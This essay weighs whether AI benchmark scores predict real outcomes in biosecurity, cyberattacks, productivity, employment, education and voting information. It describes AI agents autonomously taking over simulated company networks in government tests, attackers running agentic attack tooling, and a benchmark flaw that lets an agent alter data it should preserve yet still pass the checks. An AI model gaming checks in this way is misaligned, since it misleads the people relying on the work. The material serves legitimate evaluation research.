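The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Leading models outscored expert virologists. This raised the worry that a novice with a chatbot would now have something like an expert's help.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, puts the experts' accuracy at only 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require images. A model can beat that and still get most of the questions wrong. A virologist might notice the wrong answers, but a novice may not, and may not even know how to describe the problem. The report also cautions that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

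### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups could use the rest of the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which together represent the core steps of producing a virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions.

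Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results suggested that AI might help. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 stages, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

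### What the null result excludes

The finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a large effect in either direction. If 6.6% is the right completion rate for people without AI, the confidence interval for people with AI runs from about 1.6% to 17%, so AI could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. In both cases AI would slightly more than double the success rate, which the trial can't rule out. But the forecasts were far too high. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, and only four did. Novices found the work much harder than expected, with or without a model.

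The trial is also strong evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the virology scores, that a chatbot that outscores virologists lets a student work like one. If that were true, far more than four students would have finished. On one core task, the models often gave wrong information, and participants with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Hong and colleagues also report that between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

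The models in the trial are now out of date. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Current models are much stronger and should make some of the older models' errors, such as recommending the wrong materials, less often. The trial is therefore poor evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, but better evidence that testers shouldn't assume a high score on a written test carries over to the laboratory.

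A second reply is that people with training are more of a worry than students. They can ask better questions and spot bad advice, but they also need less help, so the uplift could be larger or smaller than it was for novices. The trial has no data on this. Among its novices, those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that using a chatbot more doesn't help much.

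The third reply, that the trial was too small, is right. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

A larger trial would still measure only part of the risk. The expected number of successful attacks is

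number of people who try × chance that each succeeds

and a trial of uplift measures only the second factor. Hong and colleagues paid their participants to attend, so the trial couldn't show whether AI makes more people willing to try. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

### Simulated company networks

In cybersecurity, testers can watch a model carry out the attack itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks and gives a model the goal of taking them over. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first full success, in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI divides that attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on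 average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Later models and versions did better. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled its success rate and solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table compares the two tests.

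| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First reported success | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with automated security controls |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| People defending it | None | None |
| Successful runs | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

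GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline is its fastest run. Some coverage set those five hours beside the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to pass a test with the time to build it. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would take.

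AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released product. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. An error in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

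Not all of these conditions inflate the score. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because solving the network doesn't show the limit of what the models can do, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is consistent on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But because all twelve runs were on the same network, they provide little evidence about what share of real companies' networks it could break into.

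Some evidence from outside the simulations is less comforting. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing login details that someone had left exposed. Carelessness of this kind can make real systems easier to break into than simulated ones, though they can also be harder because people defend them.

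### The autumn rise in attacks

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software, originally built for companies to test their own defences, that lets a model run an attack as an agent. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

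### Whether the tests predicted the rise

The test results gave good reason to expect the rise in attacks. In February, AISI estimated that the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. But the results measured only what models could do, and they included no forecast of how many attacks would follow or when.

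The timing fits loosely. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Adding that delay to Mythos Preview's success in April gives August to November, when attacks rose. This match is easy to overstate. AISI warned that open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time of testing, stalled partway through The Last Ones. Better open models may have reached attackers by September, and some attackers had access to closed models through resellers. Still, many attackers probably didn't have a model that could take over even AISI's easier network.

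The number of cyberattacks could depend more on the price of a mediocre model than on the ability of the best one, and a forecaster who looked only at the top scores would miss this. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made much less progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the expensive model succeeds against 10% of real targets and the cheap one against 1%. Each success would then cost an average of $850 with the expensive model and $119 with the cheap one.

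The most striking test result came from Zero Energy, which impressed AISI partly because the models did original security research there. The autumn attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so the rise in attacks is no evidence that they could do such research. The rise better fits an earlier NCSC forecast, which expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models in the period to 2027. ISMS.online, a compliance software company, summarizes the forecast as more intrusions with greater impact, but not new kinds of attack. Knowing how attackers behave seems to have been at least as useful as knowing models' scores.

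Better detection could also explain part of the rise. The new tools leave obvious traces, and investigators who have learned to recognize these traces will attribute more attacks to AI. The sequence of official statements is consistent with this explanation. On 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase to September, so some of it may have become visible only in hindsight.

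Better detection probably doesn't explain all of the rise, because organisations in several sectors reported actual incidents, which are harder to overlook than failed attempts. But some attackers may have switched from other tools to AI, so the total number of attacks may have grown less than the number assisted by AI.

To test fairly whether the benchmarks predict misuse, forecasters could publish a forecast when a new open model comes out, using its scores and price to estimate how many incidents will occur over the next six months. Agencies would have to count incidents the same way throughout, including those with no sign of AI, so that a general rise in crime or reporting would not be mistaken for a successful forecast.

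### Why the two fields differ

A cyber agent can carry out an entire attack in software, so a test on a simulated network is a smaller version of the real activity. A virology test measures only advice, which a person then has to understand and carry out by hand. A benchmark score is therefore more direct evidence of potential harm in cybersecurity than in biology, even though Zero Energy left out defenders.

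Feedback is also faster in cybersecurity than in biology. A command usually works or fails within seconds, and an agent can then try something else. In the laboratory, participants could lose days before learning that an early step had gone wrong. A model that is right only some of the time is much more useful to someone who can tell immediately when it is wrong.

Forecasts of misuse are easier to check in cybersecurity than in biology because there are more attackers. Criminals attack computer systems constantly, so a change in their tools can show up in national figures within months. Very few people try to make biological weapons, so a year without a biological attack would be likely whether or not models were dangerous. In biology, average uplift also matters less than what the most capable few could do, which trials of ordinary students measure poorly.

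Defenders also affect the outcome, and they can update software in a way that nobody can update the human immune system. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Software could therefore become better protected even as models' offensive scores rise, although the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more at first.

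Finally, some kinds of evidence take much longer to produce than others. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, and published the results less than three weeks later. The biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared six months after the last session, by which time developers had released stronger models. Developers deciding on biological safeguards will therefore usually have recent benchmark scores but trial results from older models.

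## Whether score gains predict use, productivity and jobs

Forecasters can test a benchmark's predictive validity for ordinary work, unlike for biological weapons, by comparing its scores with what happened later. Software companies log how often people use each model, payroll firms record who has a job, and statistical offices estimate output per hour.

Psychologists have checked hiring tests in this way for decades. In a work-sample test, an applicant does a small part of the job, such as repairing an engine. Researchers compare the scores with ratings of how well people do the whole job. They report the link as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect match. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average correlation for work samples at 0.33. Structured interviews predicted performance best,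 at 0.42, and years of experience barely predicted it, at 0.07.

A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. It means that test scores account for about 11% (0.33 squared) of the variation in performance. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two applicants will be the better worker about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

For more than twenty years, psychologists relied on a higher figure for work samples, 0.54, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. The difference comes largely from a statistical correction. Employers can rate only the people they hire, who tend to have similar scores. This makes a test seem less predictive than it is, so researchers adjusted the correlations upwards. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had chosen mostly on other grounds, so those studies needed little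 adjustment.

A study that compares only the leading AI models, whose benchmark scores are close together, may find a weak link between scores and usefulness even if the benchmark separates good models from bad ones.

Sackett and colleagues also found that tests built around a particular job tend to predict performance better than tests of general traits. This favours benchmarks such as GDPval, which use samples of real work. But the 0.33 figure can't be applied to AI, because an applicant who passes a work-sample test usually has skills the test doesn't cover, such as remembering last week's instructions, and a model with the same score may not have them.

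Few studies have tested what AI benchmark scores predict, and some of those tested only whether they predict other benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether a model's results on other benchmarks could predict its scores on economic ones. Several underlying abilities predicted those scores better than a single general index did, but only with some statistical methods. Even a clear result would not have shown whether economic benchmarks predict anything in the economy.

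### OpenAI's comparison of scores and use

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, is a rare comparison of benchmark gains with how customers used the models. It covers users of two business versions of ChatGPT. Requests per active user to the company's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Total requests per user rose only 1.4-fold, so the advanced models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. Much of the increase could therefore come from people switching models rather than giving AI more work.

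For 19 kinds of department, such as engineering, sales and administration, the researchers then compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval with how fast the advanced models' share of requests had grown. The correlation was 0.34.

A correlation of 0.34 means that the two kinds of growth share about 12% of their variation (0.34 squared). The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only 19 departments. If the departments were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes both no correlation and a strong one. A study would need about 66 departments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.34.

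Noise in the scores may hide a stronger link. If the study used GDPval's 220 public tasks, each department's score rests on about a dozen tasks on average. But the link could also be partly spurious. Technical departments use the advanced models more than other departments do, perhaps because engineers are enthusiastic about new tools. If GPT-5.6 also improved most on technical work, use could correlate with score gains even if nobody was responding to better performance.

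The study covers requests to one company's products, and the number of requests doesn't measure their value. Someone who asks three times because the first two answers were wrong makes more requests than someone who gets a good answer immediately. The researchers conclude only that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but "do not fully account for all of the factors" behind it. A stronger test would be to publish a forecast for each department before the next model is released, based on that model's GDPval gains.

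Any such forecast would also have to allow for changes over time in the link between scores and use. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point rise in a model's intelligence score now goes with 20% more traffic from developers, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. For a 20-point rise, the older figure implies that traffic would almost triple (1.69 × 1.69 ≈ 2.9), while the newer one implies a 44% increase. Perhaps cheaper models have become good enough for much of what developers do.

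Customers with access to the same models also use them very differently. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports how much text and code models generate per active user at the company's business customers. The figure for the top tenth of customers was 2.6 times that for typical customers in January and 8.3 times by June. Benchmark scores can't explain this gap, because a model's score is the same whichever firm uses it.

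### From exposed tasks to economic growth

Economists who forecast the effects of AI usually start from estimates of exposure, and rarely from benchmark scores. Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would let a person do it significantly faster without losing quality. Human reviewers and GPT-4 applied this definition to the 19,265 tasks in O*NET.

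Eloundou and colleagues rated about 15% of US workers' tasks as within reach of a language model alone, and 47% to 56% as within reach once companies had built suitable software around it. These ratings are judgements, made when GPT-4 was new, about what should be possible, and no model had to do any of the tasks. They don't forecast when firms will adopt the technology, or distinguish tasks that AI may take over from tasks it may help a person do.

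The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, turned exposure into a forecast in 2024. The method rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. If work that makes up 1% of the economy becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1% more productive. The forecast is therefore

productivity gain = share of work exposed × share of that worth automating × average cost saving

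*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical forum post, sets out the first two inputs. About 20% of work is exposed, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of that, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. With an average saving of 14.4% on that work, the gain is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's forecast for GDP as a rise of 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, which is larger because firms would also invest more.

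### What newer evidence does to the forecast

The first input now looks too low. Agents that can read files and operate programs exist today, whereas Eloundou and colleagues had to imagine such software in 2023. Replacing 20% with 50%, roughly the middle of their higher range, raises the forecast to about 1.7%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also reran Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs and counted a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

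It is harder to tell how the second input, the share of exposed work worth automating, has changed. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models, and the share depends on what AI costs. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that the price of a given quality of AI fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. But newer models generate much more text while reasoning, and the price per completed task stopped falling. A buyer who pays for finished work may therefore have gained little from cheaper tokens, although the same money may now buy work that no earlier model could do.

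The third input is the average saving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists studies in which AI raised output per worker by 14% to 15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing. These gains reduce the labour needed for each unit of output by about 13%, 21% and 33% respectively (for software development, 1 − 1/1.26 ≈ 0.21). Labour is only part of a firm's costs, so these studies don't clearly contradict an average saving of 14.4%.

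Benchmark results could badly distort this input. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* quotes OpenAI's finding that models did the tasks about 100 times more cheaply than experts, but that figure covers only the cost of running the model. Putting that 99% saving into Acemoglu's formula would raise the forecast from 0.66% to almost 4.6%. Yet when Patwardhan and colleagues allowed for checking and redoing the work, GPT-5 made professionals only 12% faster.

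The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, made a much larger forecast in 2025. Its economists expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years, according to Stanford HAI. That compounds to a gain of 4% to 14%. Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.66%, but that difference can't plausibly explain a gap of up to twentyfold.

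*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could change it. This objection is strong for long-term forecasts, because the formula adds up savings on work that people already do and would miss most of the benefit if AI found new medicines or sped up AI research. Over the next few years, though, most of the measurable effect will probably come from savings on existing work, and the formula at least shows which number two forecasters disagree about.

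### Productivity so far

US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. According to Stanford HAI, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggests that this may reflect the early stages of a "J-curve", in which firms bear the costs of adopting a technology before the larger gains appear. One good year is weak evidence of this, because productivity growth varies for many reasons.

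Estimates of how much AI itself has raised productivity differ greatly. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used workers' reports of time saved to calculate that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.1% to 1.3%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that AI added 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025. The two estimates measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from how much each relies on workers' reports.

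Those reports can be very optimistic. In OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI 2025 Report* (2025), workers say AI saves them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. These workers are at companies that use AI, so their experience may not be typical. Their estimates may also be wrong, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Saved time raises output only if people use it productively.

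Studies of firms don't rely on workers' impressions, but their findings also differ. Research on 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024 found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with larger gains at firms that spent more on training. But a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that most firms had seen minimal gains. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

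### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed US payroll records up to September 2025. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to the least exposed. The comparison accounts for how each firm was doing, so the drop doesn't simply reflect struggling employers cutting staff. The number of software developers in this age group fell by nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing.

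A second study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, followed 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. It also found a sharp fall in junior employment, which came from slower hiring rather than dismissals.

Other studies give reasons for doubt:

- Frank and colleagues found that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.
- Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that from 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed.
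- The European study found no fall in employment at firms that adopted AI, at least in the short run.

The unemployment figures and the payroll records conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer can't appear in the unemployment figures as an unemployed programmer. Workers aged 22 to 25 are also a small group. If they made up 8% of an occupation, a 16% fall in their numbers would reduce its total employment by only 1.3%, which growth among older workers could easily offset.

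The timing that Frank and colleagues found is harder to explain by AI. Technology companies had hired heavily before 2022 and interest rates then rose, so junior hiring would probably have slowed even without AI. AI may have deepened or prolonged the fall, since the gap between more and less exposed young workers began to widen in mid-2024, when the models were much better. The evidence supports some effect of AI on young people's hiring, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of that effect confidently.

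All of these data predate the strongest current agents. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, about a third of employers expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, while 43% expected little or no change. These expectations are also forecasts and shouldn't be counted as job losses.

### Scores, exposure or use

Exposure currently explains the pattern among young workers best, mainly because it is the measure researchers have tested. It separates occupations where young people's employment fell more from those where it fell less. It explains unemployment poorly, and it can't explain why 23-year-old and 45-year-old developers fared so differently, since both have the same exposure rating.

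Benchmark scores have the same limitation, because a model's score on programming tasks is the same whichever developer's job it is used to predict. Junior staff may do more of the short, well-specified tasks that benchmarks contain, while senior staff decide what to build and check the result. A researcher could test this by listing the tasks that people of different ages do in one occupation, scoring models on each list, and checking whether the scores predict changes in hiring. None of the employment studies described above did this.

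Actual use is the better predictor of productivity. The European study compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, and training made a further difference that neither exposure nor a test score would measure. Use would probably be the best predictor for jobs too, if researchers could match payroll records with what each firm does with AI. They would still need to distinguish firms that stop hiring because of AI from firms that turn to AI because they can't afford to hire.

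### Why large score gains have had small effects so far

GDPval's top score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months, but nothing in the national statistics has changed by a comparable amount. The three main explanations for this lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Firms that reorganise around AI gain a lot, and others catch up later even if models stop improving |
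| Benchmarks test the wrong tasks | Even the heaviest users gain much less than scores suggest, and more realistic tests predict gains better |
| Statistics miss the effects | Direct measurements find benefits that official figures omit |

Slow adoption accounts for part of the gap. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% used agents. Staff can ask a chatbot questions without any reorganisation, but a company has to reorganise work to have an agent handle invoices.

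Use of agents is now growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. If delay were the whole explanation, OpenAI's own staff should be getting most of the benefits that benchmark scores suggest. The median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as much text through AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't measure how much legal work got done.

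Even at OpenAI, where adoption is almost complete, models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. This supports the second explanation. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. The paper examines 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In one, an agent must write a program that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic checks confirm that the program runs and that the uploaded file isn't empty, but none compares the file with the original list. In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could change the data it was supposed to preserve and still pass.

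An employer who relied on that upload would soon find the invented users, and someone would have to correct the records. Errors like this and bottlenecks within a job that AI doesn't speed up would reduce the gains even at a firm that had adopted every available tool.

The third explanation also has good evidence, but mostly about consumers and prices. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion the year before. GDP leaves this out because most of the tools are free or nearly free. The $172 billion equals only about half a percent of US GDP.

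Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same software from month to month. If a developer replaces a model with a much better one at the same price, this method records no price change. Using a price index, Zhu estimates that the method misses 87% of the fall in AI prices, so it also understates how much the AI industry produces.

Using benchmarks to correct official figures would add the benchmarks' own faults to those figures. When Zhu removed tests that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated yearly price change shifted by two-thirds. A benchmark can therefore be reliable enough for choosing a model but not for measuring growth.

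The three explanations are compatible, but delay and poorly chosen tests probably matter most for jobs and output at ordinary firms. Missing statistics can't explain why executives themselves report small gains. Delay and poorly chosen tests are harder to separate, because both predict small effects at first. The best way to tell them apart would be to follow early adopters for several years. If their gains levelled off while scores kept rising, that would point to poorly chosen tests.

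### Productivity as an alarm

*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarizes Ajeya Cotra's view that "we need some kind of real-world measure" before sounding an alarm about explosive progress, and that the ultimate measure is observed productivity. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real-world tasks. Developers also choose when to publish scores, so a company could keep a much stronger model to itself and use it to build the next one.

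The usual reply, and part of the case for building GDPval, is that productivity data arrive too late. National statistics are also too noisy to show a modest effect. If productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year and AI adds half a point to annual growth, economists would need about 31 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If AI added three points, a single year would probably be enough, but by then the transformation would be under way. The J-curve makes the delay worse, since measured productivity may stay flat or fall while firms reorganise.

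Cotra's proposal partly avoids this problem by looking inside AI companies, where the effects of AI on AI research should appear first. Two measures are the share of a company's software changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, with little human involvement, and how much decision-making authority the company gives its models. Cotra also wants more randomized trials like METR's, including trials that companies run when they introduce new tools to their own staff. Under the proposal, developers would also publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

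Companies may not want to reveal such figures. An outside body could publish an industry average, but there are so few leading developers that people could probably guess each company's numbers. A government agency could collect the data confidentially, though Cotra doubts that a small agency would interpret them quickly enough or convince the public. Data from AI companies could show that AI research was speeding up long before national statistics did, but they would be a poor guide to whether other workplaces, such as hospitals or insurers, were changing.

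Cotra also recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters for predictions six months, one year and five years ahead. They predict benchmark scores and events such as companies reporting that AI has slowed their hiring. Over time, the panel could show whether the people who are best at forecasting scores are also best at forecasting what happens to jobs.

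## Social effects that task scores do not record

Productivity and employment figures capture only some of AI's effects on society. A chatbot can change how well a student learns algebra, whether a voter turns up on the right day, or how often a lonely person calls a friend. None of this would appear in payroll records, and the chatbot's score on a maths or general-knowledge test wouldn't predict it. These effects most challenge the sixth premise, that the outcome researchers measure is the one society cares about.

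### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) divides evaluations into three levels according to what the tester studies, using misinformation as an example.

| Level | What the tester studies | Question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system and its output | How often does it state falsehoods? |
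| Human interaction | People using the system | Do people believe them? |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, groups, the economy and the environment | Does the public become worse informed, or lose trust in the media? |

Benchmarks evaluate capability. The trials with doctors and programmers studied human interaction, and the research on young workers' jobs studied systemic impact. A result at one of these levels can suggest what to look for at the next. For instance, if a chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish, Spanish speakers may end up worse informed. But the chatbot's answers alone don't show whether that happens, because it also depends on who uses the chatbot and what other sources they have.

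Some systemic effects can't be seen in single answers. Suppose ten employers each screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, almost no qualified applicant will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, 10% of qualified applicants will be rejected by all ten. The software is 90% accurate on qualified applicants in both cases, so no test of one program could distinguish the two cases.

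Weidinger and colleagues also point out that a harm can be too small to detect in individual users and still matter across a population. A chatbot might shift its users' opinions so slightly that a trial with a few hundred people would not detect the change, but the same shift across millions of people, all in one direction, could decide a close election.

### Learning with and without the chatbot

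Some effects on an individual also can't be seen in a chatbot's answers, because they appear only after the conversation ends. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested for such an effect in a Turkish high school with nearly a thousand students. They used GPT-4, an older model, so the effect sizes are out of date. Some students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers. The others had only their books and notes.

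The ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. At the end of each of the four sessions, the students took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the group that had practised without AI.

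Someone who knew GPT-4's score on a maths benchmark could have correctly guessed that students would solve more practice problems with it, but could not have predicted the exam results. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so the difference between them came from how they responded to students, which a maths score doesn't measure.

How much the 17% matters depends partly on what the students will need later. Someone who will always have a chatbot may not miss the ability to solve equations by hand, but may still need enough maths to notice when the chatbot is wrong. Each exam came soon after the practice, so the trial can't show whether the students caught up later.

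### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries, with questions taken word for word from popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or contained a factual error, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day or missing a deadline.

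Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If each service answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. An estimate of how often voters get such answers should therefore weight each service by how many voters use it, and could be well below the overall rate of 13.9%.

A second test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), also found large differences between models. It rated 84% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers accurate, compared with 61% of those from Meta's Muse Spark. Every model in that test did worse in Spanish, often because it gave the main fact but left out exceptions or details a voter needs. In Gardner's test, 32% of the Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. It isn't obvious how to score a refusal,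 because it may leave a voter better off than a confident wrong answer would, but only if the voter then looks up the official website.

To estimate how many people lost their vote, a researcher would need several more numbers:

votes lost = voters who ask × share of answers that could mislead × share of misled voters who don't check × share of those who then fail to vote

If 500,000 voters in a state asked a chatbot how to vote, 5.9% got a misleading answer, a fifth of those acted on it without checking, and a quarter of that group ended up not voting, about 1,475 people would lose their vote. The 5.9% comes from the test, but the other figures are invented. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes ways this could happen, such as missing a deadline or sending in an incomplete application, but these descriptions don't show how often it happens.

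The calculation also needs a comparison with the sources voters would otherwise have used. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University: "It is important to think about what is the alternative." Without chatbots, few voters would spend hours in the county clerk's office. If the same people had used a source that misled 4% of them, the chatbots would account for only 475 of the lost votes. If it had misled 8%, the chatbots would have saved 525 votes. Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but says the AI tools are becoming more accurate.

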